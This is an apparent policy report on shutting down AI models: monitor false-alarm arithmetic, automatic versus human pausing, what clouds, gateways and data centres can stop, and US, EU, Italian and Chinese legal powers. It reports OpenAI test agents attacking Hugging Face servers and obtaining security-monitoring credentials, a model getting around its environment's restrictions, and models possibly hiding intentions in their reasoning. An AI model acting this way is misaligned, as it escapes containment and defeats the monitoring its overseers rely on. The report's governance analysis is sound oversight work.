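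Paging staff also achieves nothing unless they act, and those who received the June alert let the test continue. According to Fortune (2026), research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is an unreliable guide to its aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. In July, the agents were often quite open about what they were doing, which made the later search easier.

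Testing the monitors on incidents their designers have not seen would be more informative. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists methods that include simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system.

### Human or automatic decisions

OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. In September, its process still relied on people. At the time, Congress was considering the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a shutdown.

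Automatic triggers are faster than people, but the July attack was slow enough for people to have stopped it. The agents took nearly 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of machines. A team that noticed at the start and took an hour to respond would have prevented much of the damage. A faster attack would leave less time for human review, and OpenAI expects later attacks to be more sophisticated.

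False alarms are the main argument for keeping people involved. Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of which are dangerous. Its monitor flags 99 per cent of the dangerous sessions and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. A second, more expensive check then examines every flagged session and still flags 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

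| | After the first check | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sessions flagged per day | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Harmless sessions flagged per day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | About 50% |
| Staff time at 30 minutes per alarm | 505 hours | 10 hours |

If the whole model were shut down at every alarm from the first check alone, it would be shut down about 1,000 times a day, nearly always by mistake. Having people review those alarms instead would take more than 60 staff working eight-hour days. The second check makes human review practical, though slightly more of the dangerous sessions go undetected. OpenAI similarly uses cheap detectors to monitor everything and passes suspicious cases to slower, more expensive investigators. The second check helps less if both checks make the same mistakes, for example because both rely on a misleading chain of thought.

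Whether to wait for a person also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm done while waiting for a human decision, and *C* the cost of a needless pause. Pausing automatically is better when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If only 1 per cent of alarms are real, a pause is justified only when the harm from waiting is more than 99 times the harm from a needless pause. If half are real, the harm from waiting only has to be the greater of the two. Pausing one session does little harm, so a developer can often automate it even with a poor monitor, but withdrawing a whole model needs much stronger evidence.

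OpenAI has already automated the pausing of single sessions. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another research model, used internally for long tasks. After the model got around restrictions on its environment, OpenAI suspended access and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user lets the work continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often.

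However, the user who resumes a session is often the person who most wants the work finished. That may be acceptable when a model has used the wrong file, but after a suspected break-in, someone outside the project should decide whether to resume.

Automatic shutdown also depends on equipment that the model cannot disable. In July, the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool, though the company does not report that they used the credentials to switch it off. OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop models' output if it goes down itself. A fault in Control Room could therefore halt experiments across the company even when no model has misbehaved.

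## What cloud providers, resellers and data centres can stop

Many people who use a model never deal with its developer. A bank may buy Claude through its Amazon account, and a programmer may use the same model through another company's coding tool. Each company between the user and the model can refuse to pass requests on, and some also own the machines that run the model.

In a cloud marketplace, a cloud company offers models from many developers and bills customers for using them. Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Model Garden and Microsoft Foundry all sell Anthropic's models. A gateway takes requests in one format and forwards them to whichever developer or cloud serves the model the customer names. Other firms rent out bare servers, on which customers install their own software. A data-centre operator supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network connections, and may or may not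 own the servers inside.

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | The customer, the model requested and, for some models, stored prompts and answers | One customer, or one model in every region | Every product that uses the model through that cloud |
| Gateway | Prompts and answers as they pass through | Requests from its own customers | Nobody else, and its customers can go elsewhere |
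| Bare-server host | Billing details and how heavily the hardware is working | A customer's account and servers | Users of anything else the customer runs there |
| Data-centre operator | The tenant's name, electricity use and volume of network traffic | Power or network for a rack, a hall or a building | Neighbours on the same supply |

### Cloud marketplaces

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs Bedrock from its own copies of the models. According to AWS's *Data protection* documentation, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that it owns and operates, with one account per developer in each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). Developers have no access to these accounts, so Anthropic cannot switch off Claude on Bedrock itself and has to ask AWS to do it.

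AWS also sells Claude through another service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic can probably act alone. AWS (2026) says that Anthropic operates this service, while AWS handles billing and login. A customer could use both services and pay for them on the same Amazon bill without noticing that different companies control them.

Microsoft hosts the Claude models in Foundry on Azure, its own cloud (Microsoft, 2026). But Anthropic promises customers a given level of availability, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). If Microsoft stopped a model, Anthropic might be responsible to customers for the interruption.

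A marketplace's terms also let it act against its own customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows it to suspend a customer's access to one model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the terms or fails to answer questions about its use. AWS emails those questions to the address on the account, so a company that never checks that mailbox could lose access without having misused anything. These rules are less useful when the fault is in the model, because most of the customers AWS would have to cut off have done nothing wrong.

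How much AWS can see depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.8, for example, AWS stores no prompts or answers. With Fable 5 and its successors, AWS keeps all of them for up to 30 days, scans them automatically and may have staff read the ones its classifiers flag. Anthropic requires this review as a condition of access, and Bedrock returns an error if a customer's settings forbid it.

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS said customers had to agree to let it share this data with Anthropic. AWS has since taken over the review and shares none of the content with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Built-in filters still block some dangerous requests as they arrive. But AWS now has to find misuse that shows up only as a pattern across many requests, and its scans run after the answers have gone out. Until 31 December 2026, AWS also exempts eligible business customers from storage,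 so it has no old prompts from them to search.

### How the June withdrawal reached the resellers

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic also had to get its resellers to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AWS posted its notice to customers at 9:26 pm ET, 4 hours 5 minutes after the government's order. The notice covered "all users in all regions", but Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) shows that AWS filed it under its Northern Virginia region only.

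Anthropic's own API was still answering Willison's script 32 minutes after that notice. AWS may have cut off its customers sooner than Anthropic did, but the notice gives only the time of the announcement, and AWS did not publish when Bedrock last answered a request to either model.

The other marketplaces published less. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the arrival of Fable 5 on 9 June but not its suspension. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry must both have lost access to the model, because Anthropic later named them among the services where it would restore access. Neither company gave times, so outsiders cannot work out when the last public copy stopped.

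Companies that offered Fable 5 through Anthropic or a cloud provider had no copy of their own to switch off. Once Anthropic and the cloud providers refused requests for the model, it failed in every product that depended on them, whether or not the product's owner had acted. GitHub (2026) announced on 12 June that it had suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot coding assistant. GitLab, a rival coding platform, still listed the model on 13 June. According to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), users who selected it got an error until engineers removed it, and had to choose another model by hand.

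The gateways also differed in what they told customers. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told customers that the company had suspended the model for everyone and did not know if or when it would return. Netlify, which runs a similar service, posted a notice at 4:25 am ET on 13 June, 11 hours after the order, saying that requests were failing. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, 16 days before Anthropic restored the model, so anyone relying on that status page would have thought Fable 5 was back.

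Gateways can make a halt harder when they have several routes to the same model. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* advertised access to Fable 5 through Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and AWS from a single gateway. Customers can switch to a working cloud during an outage, but all four companies also have to withdraw the model before the gateway's customers lose it. A gateway can close every route itself. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* reports that the company blocked Fable 5 on both its Anthropic and AWS routes and set its software to skip the model, and attributes the suspension to a usage-policy matter with Anthropic.

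Customers may not know which routes their own software uses to reach a model. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to check whether any supplier could still be sending requests to a suspended model. It also suggested checking aliases (alternative names for a model) and fallback settings. It did not report finding any supplier that had kept a suspended model running.

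The model returned to AWS quickly once the government allowed it. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese technology company Classmethod, reports that the model was working on AWS on 1 July, the day Anthropic restored it on its own services.

### What a host knows about rented servers

A company that rents out bare servers has a harder job than a marketplace, because it doesn't choose the software that runs on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how such companies, which it calls compute providers, could help enforce AI rules. It compares them to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to let some board. Its definition excludes marketplaces that offer ready-made models, although it suggests similar duties could work there too.

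Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles. As securers, they protect weights and other secrets from theft. As record keepers, they log how much computing power each customer used, so investigators can later trace an incident to a customer. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some facts about what customers are running. As enforcers, they restrict access for customers who break the rules, and might disable an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

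The main argument for using these companies is that a regulator would have to deal with only a handful of hosts, each serving several AI developers. The hosts also already collect much of the necessary data for billing. Heim and colleagues think a host could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running inference at scale, and could measure the computing power used. For instance, training tends to keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' waking hours.

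Heim and colleagues note that a host could not verify which data a customer had trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Without that access, the host would probably also have difficulty telling one model from another. If a government told it to stop a certain model, it might have to ask the customer which servers were running the model, or turn off all of the customer's servers.

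Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while chips process it, so even the owner of the hardware cannot read it. Heim and colleagues hope that it will eventually let customers prove facts about their workloads without revealing the contents. Until then, a host whose customers use it may struggle to detect misuse or to attribute it to a model. The host can still switch off a customer's servers, because it only needs to know which servers that customer is using.

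Identifying customers is not trivial either. A customer that loses its account can open another under a different company's name unless the host checks who is behind it. In 2024, the United States was moving towards compulsory checks. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to large domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), included customer checks for large computing clusters, but it never became law.

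Heim and colleagues would apply their scheme only to customers who use large amounts of computing power. This protects small customers' privacy and works for overseeing training, but inference needs far fewer chips than training does. A host that examined every customer with more than 1,000 chips would notice a company training a frontier model on 10,000 chips, but not a thief running a stolen copy of the model on eight. Lowering the threshold to eight would bring in many ordinary businesses and university laboratories.

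A customer can also move to another host. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work may move to countries with weaker oversight, and conclude that their scheme depends on many governments adopting it. Moving is easiest for someone running a few copies of a model, who needs only the weights and another host with suitable chips. A developer serving millions of people would have to find thousands of available chips at short notice, so losing a host could keep much of its service down for some time.

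In June 2026, cloud companies took on two of these roles, but not quite in the way Heim and colleagues describe. In their account, a host discovers a violation by checking a customer's workload, then reports it to a regulator or cuts the customer off. Amazon reported a problem to the government, but its researchers had found it by testing Fable 5's safeguards. The government gave its order to the developer, and AWS then withdrew the model at the developer's request.

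### Cutting the power at a known site

If a data centre operator knows which racks run a model, it can stop the copies on them by cutting the power, which doesn't depend on the software. It has to disconnect the backup batteries and generators as well as the grid supply, because they would otherwise keep the servers running. The stored weights survive, so the copies can start again once the power returns.

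The operator could disconnect the network instead. The model would keep running, but nobody outside could send it requests, and an agent inside could not reach other companies' systems. This may be better when investigators want to examine what is in memory, which a power cut would erase. The operator would have to find every connection, including any separate link engineers use to manage the machines remotely.

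The harm to bystanders depends on how selectively the operator can switch off equipment. In a hypothetical hall of 200 racks, an AI developer rents 20. An operator that can switch off racks individually can shut down those 20 without affecting the other tenants, but one that can only switch off the whole hall also shuts down the other 180, whose tenants might include a hospital and a payments company. If one developer fills the whole data centre, there are no other tenants to harm, but everyone who uses the developer's models from that site still loses them.

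Power cuts work only at sites that someone has identified and can reach. Researchers have proposed remote controls built into the chips, which might remove the need to enter the site.

### Regions and clouds

A large service runs in several places so that a fire or power cut at one doesn't stop it. This also limits what one host can do. In another invented example, a developer serves a model from four regions, two at cloud A and two at cloud B. Each region can handle 40 per cent of peak traffic.

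| What stops | Remaining capacity, as a share of peak traffic | What users notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160% | Nothing |
| One region | 120% | Perhaps a brief interruption |
| Cloud A, both regions | 80% | Delays or refusals at busy times |
| Both clouds | 0% | The model is unavailable |

Cloud A can make the service worse but cannot end it. Outside the busiest hours, many users might not notice that the developer had lost half its servers.

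Spreading a service over several regions of one cloud gives less protection, because those regions share software and managers. The provider can withdraw a model from all of them at once, as AWS did in June. A fault can also affect every region. On 17 June 2026, most of the advanced models in GitHub Copilot became unavailable in all regions for about 69 minutes. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026), a single configuration change caused the outage, and engineers restored the models by reversing it. Customers could still use the few models that the change had not affected. A deliberate change could presumably have removed the same models from every region.

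Google Cloud has also had faults that crossed regions. In February 2026, users of its Gemini models saw more errors on the global endpoint, an address that is not tied to one region. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) lists several other products in the same incident, including its customer-support service. In a larger outage on 12 June 2025, most of the company's products had recovered by 1:45 pm Pacific time. Some models in its Model Garden were still producing errors at 4:13 pm, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). A host that stops shared systems to stop one model may therefore interrupt many other services, some of which may take hours to recover.

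### Developers that own their data centres

Google develops Gemini and runs it in its own data centres, so no outside cloud company could remove a model that Google decided to keep running there. Google can withdraw Anthropic's models from Google Cloud, but Anthropic has no similar power over Gemini. Meta also uses most of its computing power itself.

Heim and colleagues want the duties of a compute provider to apply to these companies too. Under their proposal, a developer could not avoid the rules by describing its work as internal use or by failing to list itself as a customer. The rules would oblige Google's data-centre staff to keep records and act on violations. But the staff would still work for Google, and its executives could overrule a decision to stop one of its models.

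The remaining outsiders are suppliers such as the electricity company and network carriers. Backup generators can replace the grid for a while, and a large site usually has several network connections. Cutting off a Google data centre could also interrupt email, search and the work of unrelated cloud customers. A government that wants to stop only the model has to order the developer to stop it, and then find a way to check that the developer has complied.

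## What governments can order today

To stop a hosted model, a government usually has to go through the company that runs it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department did this with a letter to Anthropic, which then withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request the withdrawal of a model. National data-protection authorities have restricted chatbots since 2023, and Chinese regulators can suspend AI services that operate in China. The EU and China wrote their rules for AI, while the American law is older and mainly covers goods and know-how that cross borders.

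### The letter to Anthropic

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing a rule for all exporters. It can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular export. The company must comply as soon as the letter arrives. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mentions that the chip designer Nvidia received such letters in 2025.

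At first, lawyers had to guess which powers Commerce had used on Anthropic. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The letter required a licence for any transfer of the two models to a foreign person, anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is the 2018 act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

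Anthropic could have applied for a licence, so Commerce had not technically ordered a shutdown. But Anthropic had no licence on 12 June, so serving any foreign user would have broken the order. Two weeks later, Commerce lifted Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June.

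### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts both sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as exports. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. If a company in Ohio shows a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in its office, that counts as an export to Canada.

Anthropic could not have sorted its users correctly even by checking passports, because the regulations do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. A French citizen could use Fable 5 if she had a green card, but not if she was on a temporary visa.

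Many people also use a model through someone else's software. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that a deemed export could occur when a foreign employee used an internal tool or agent that passed requests to a controlled model. Anthropic might see only the employer's API key and not know who had typed the question.

If a service had 60 million users who were foreign persons, a nationality check that correctly identified 99.9 per cent of them would still let 60,000 through. Turning the models off for everyone was therefore the only quick way to be sure of complying with the export order. The U.S. Code makes it unlawful to break such an order or to help someone else break it, which gave the companies reselling Fable 5 a reason to withdraw it too.

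The next order of this kind may affect fewer people. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can verify the nationality of enough customers, it could comply with another order by cutting off non-Americans while still serving Americans.

### Whether export law covers a remote service

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's export-control authority plausible but shows that it depends on what counts as the export. The model's weights are the best fit, but users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on the weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these employees may include the researchers needed to fix the fault.

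A model's answers could also count as technology under export law if they contained information necessary to build something the law already controls, such as certain cyberattack software. But Commerce imposed its requirement on the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

Access itself is the most doubtful case for export controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when the customer received no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies still rely on these opinions, and BIS has left them on its website. Fable 5 users seem to be in the same position, since they send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back.

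The government's best reply is probably that customers can use a model for distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way, so access can transfer some of the technology. *Harvard Law Review* compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously work out source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering. Even then, the risk comes from customers who send huge numbers of requests, but Commerce's letter also covered a student who asked ten questions.

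Members of Congress seem to have doubted that BIS already had this power. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, but the bill was still pending in June. In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access, which it describes as covering advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026). The rule does not settle whether chatting with a model is an export.

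Both grounds in the letter also have problems. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but Commerce used it to restrict Canadians and Britons too. The section on emerging technologies provides for an interagency process, with public comment, to identify which technologies need controls. The Commerce Secretary may then control a technology "identified pursuant to" that process, including by telling a company it needs a licence.

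Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process and whether other public models had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right that the regulation on military intelligence does not require review, but his claim is hard to reconcile with the wording on emerging technologies.

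### A halt that ended before a court could rule

A company has fewer ways to challenge an is-informed letter than most other government orders. The U.S. Code exempts export-control functions, such as issuing these letters, from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public rulemaking and provide for judicial review. Companies can still argue that an agency has exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

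Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made the first of these arguments in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. It also argued that Commerce was restricting informational materials, such as publications, which Congress has exempted from some controls. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic restored Fable 5 eight days after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case without any court deciding that question.

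Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results this way, and the dates support this, since few lawsuits finish in 18 days. But if every developer negotiates, the government can keep using a power that no court has examined.

### Requests and other emergency powers

The government can also make voluntary requests of developers. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licence requirement. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI did so (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

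The June letter has made such requests harder to refuse. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS could restrict the models of developers who stayed outside the voluntary scheme, and that companies now knew this. A request can take effect as soon as the company agrees, and it leaves no formal order to challenge. It is easiest to grant before a launch, when no customers depend on the model.

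Lawyers have suggested several other powers, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. It covers many dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, as well as exports, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But it exempts informational materials, which may include a model's answers. The section of export law on emerging technologies that Commerce cited contains the same exemption, although *Harvard Law Review* treats the exemption as a reason to prefer export law.

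Executive Order 13873 of 2019 concerns foreign adversaries' influence over American information technology. It mainly covers technology coming into the country, so it is poorly suited to stopping an American model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, identifies the rules on arms exports as another possible power. Using them would probably require the government to classify the model as a defence article.

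The government does not appear to have used any of these alternatives to halt an AI model. All of them depend on some foreign involvement, so none obviously lets it stop an American from using an American model at home. It stopped such use in June only because Anthropic could not separate its American users from the rest.

### The European Union's procedure

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission direct authority over companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Most of the companies' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office handles enforcement. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a procedure that is meant to escalate.

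Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents, such as a developer's safety tests. If these are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through an API or to its source code.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold formal talks with the provider, called a structured dialogue. If the provider offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case while the model stays on the market.

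Article 93 sets no deadlines. The estimate below assumes that the Commission goes through every step and that the provider cooperates.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider supplies documents | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| AI Office evaluates the model | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Structured dialogue | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Commission makes its request and the provider withdraws the model | 1 week | 4 weeks |
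| Total | 9 weeks | 28 weeks |

The Commission could probably move faster in an emergency. The dialogue is optional, and Article 93 explicitly requires a prior evaluation only when the Commission asks for measures to reduce a risk. If another government had already shown that a model was dangerous, the Commission might be able to request its withdrawal within days.

The EU's AI Office has shown little sign of wanting to use its formal powers quickly. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission's answer for companies, the office calls informal technical talks its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks fail. Christoph judges the office badly understaffed. The Commission's record with social networks also suggests a slow pace. It opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in December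 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 to remove a model in the four months since it gained the power. Its power over some older models is also limited for now because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with their duties.

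If a provider refuses a request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot switch the model off itself, and the provider could keep it running while asking the EU's courts to review the fine.

### What it means to recall downloaded weights

The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, or to take it out of service or disable its use. The act doesn't define recall separately for models, so lawyers would probably start from this definition. A developer that has released a model's weights has no register of who holds them, so it can't write to every holder and arrange a fix, as a carmaker can when it recalls cars with faulty brakes.

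For a hosted model, the developer can do all of this by turning off its service in the EU. For downloaded weights, it could delete the file from its website, ask hosts such as Hugging Face to do the same, and tell known business customers to stop using the model. It could also change the licence for future users. The clinic that runs DeepSeek R1 on its own server could ignore these steps and keep using the model.

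The word "aiming" may protect a developer from an impossible duty, since the developer could argue that it complied by doing what it could. But the Commission might then record a recall as successful while thousands of copies were still running. Europe's national authorities have more practical experience of stopping AI services than the Commission, and their orders have run into the same problem.

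### National blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its objections included the use of personal data to train ChatGPT and the lack of age checks. The order amounted to a shutdown in Italy, because ChatGPT can hardly answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

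The Garante then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI gave users more information, added a way to object to the use of their data for training, and asked users their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block. During the block, people in Italy could still reach it through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

The Garante had less success with DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, it asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately. By then, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who already had it could reportedly keep using it, and the website still worked for many. The order did not affect copies of DeepSeek's open-weight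 models on Italian computers.

South Korea got DeepSeek to agree to a partial block. The company suspended new downloads of its app there on 15 February 2025, on the privacy regulator's advice, and resumed them on 28 April after changing its privacy practices. Existing users kept their access. Suspending downloads mostly keeps out new users, so it would be a poor way to stop a model if the danger came from people already using it.

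A national authority in the EU would now find it harder to repeat the 2023 order. OpenAI has since made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users' data, which puts Ireland's regulator in charge of most cases. Other authorities can still act alone in an emergency, but only for up to three months.

### China's powers over registered services

China requires many chatbots to register before they open to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since 15 August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

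When a service breaks China's rules, regulators can warn the provider or set a deadline for changes. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. For services based abroad, the Cyberspace Administration can have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking the service on Chinese networks.

Chinese regulators have used their powers over AI products on a large scale. In June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and agents. That total includes many small products and does not show how many were shut down. No leading Chinese model appears to have been publicly withdrawn, as Fable 5 was.

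The best example of a fast shutdown involved only one function. During China's national university entrance exams in June 2025, several rival companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, stopped their chatbots from answering questions about photographs so that pupils could not use them to cheat. The companies disabled the function across the country for the same few days, then restored it. It is unclear whether a regulator ordered this.

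The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company that runs a model only for its own staff. Chinese regulators also cannot use them to stop people abroad from running a Chinese model they have already downloaded.

### How the powers compare

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Territory | Review | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US is-informed letter | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, or control of an emerging technology | Immediate in law; hours in June 2026 | Foreign persons anywhere | Limited; no ruling on AI models | Penalties under export law |
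| EU Article 93 | Breach of duties or a serious risk | An estimated 9 to 28 weeks, perhaps days in an emergency | EU market | EU courts | Fines |
| Data-protection order | Unlawful use of personal data | About a day for ChatGPT | One country | National courts | Fines, and sometimes removal from app stores |
| Chinese service rules | Illegal content or breach of the service rules | No fixed time | Mainland China | Chinese courts and administrative appeals | Penalties and network blocking |

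How quickly an agency can act depends heavily on how much it has to establish first. BIS could act within a day of Amazon's warning because it did not have to publish its evidence or consult anyone outside the government. The AI Office is likely to collect more evidence before it acts, which would reduce the risk of a mistaken halt but make it harder to stop a model in time.

The conditions for using these powers also leave gaps. Export law would have been poorly suited to stopping the OpenAI test agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because no foreign customer was using them. A data-protection authority could object to the theft of personal data, but only after learning of it.

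An order can also affect users its wording does not cover, as Commerce's letter affected American users. A European request would probably have a narrower effect, because a company can block most users in a region by their network addresses, as OpenAI did in Italy, and keep the model available elsewhere.

All four powers work best on a company that wants to keep doing business in the country giving the order. Anthropic's offices and staff are largely in the United States, so it had little choice but to comply with the Commerce Department. DeepSeek's were in China, so Italy's Garante had no comparable leverage over it.

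## Sanctions and cutoffs of cloud and AI services across borders

A government can cut off foreign customers of a supplier based in its own country. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, then chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), and he later lost his Microsoft email account in The Hague. That July, Microsoft cut off an Indian oil refiner because of European sanctions. In September, Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit under the company's own rules.

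These were cutoffs rather than halts, because other customers kept the service. The affected customers lost mostly email and storage. But companies sell AI models through the same accounts, contracts and clouds, so a customer could lose access to a hosted model in the same way.

### How a cutoff works

A company may cut off a customer because a state orders it to, because it fears a sanction might apply, or because the customer has broken the company's own rules. US sanctions on International Criminal Court (ICC) officials bar US companies from giving them financial, material or technological services. A violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine or both, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Because these penalties fall on the supplier, it has a reason to cut off customers even when it is unsure whether the sanctions apply, which lawyers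 call overcompliance.

The company then has to work out which of its customers the rule covers. It has several clues, none of them reliable.

| Clue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The country a request comes from | The user may connect through a VPN or a server abroad |
| Payment details | Who pays, and from where | A reseller may pay on the user's behalf |
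| Ownership | Who controls the customer | The real owner may stand behind several other companies |
| Nationality | Whether a rule about foreigners applies | Many employees may share one company account |

The US Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if listed people together own at least 50 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. Suppose a listed person owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of an engineering firm. The person's economic share of the firm is only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6), but the Treasury still treats the firm as sanctioned because each stake is at least half. If the holding company cut its stake in the firm to 49 per cent, the firm would fall outside the rule, even if the same person still ran it.

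Suspending an account is easy, but the consequences for the customer depend on the service. A customer cut off from an AI model stops getting answers, while one cut off from email or cloud storage may also lose access to its own records, which can be much harder to replace.

### The prosecutor's email

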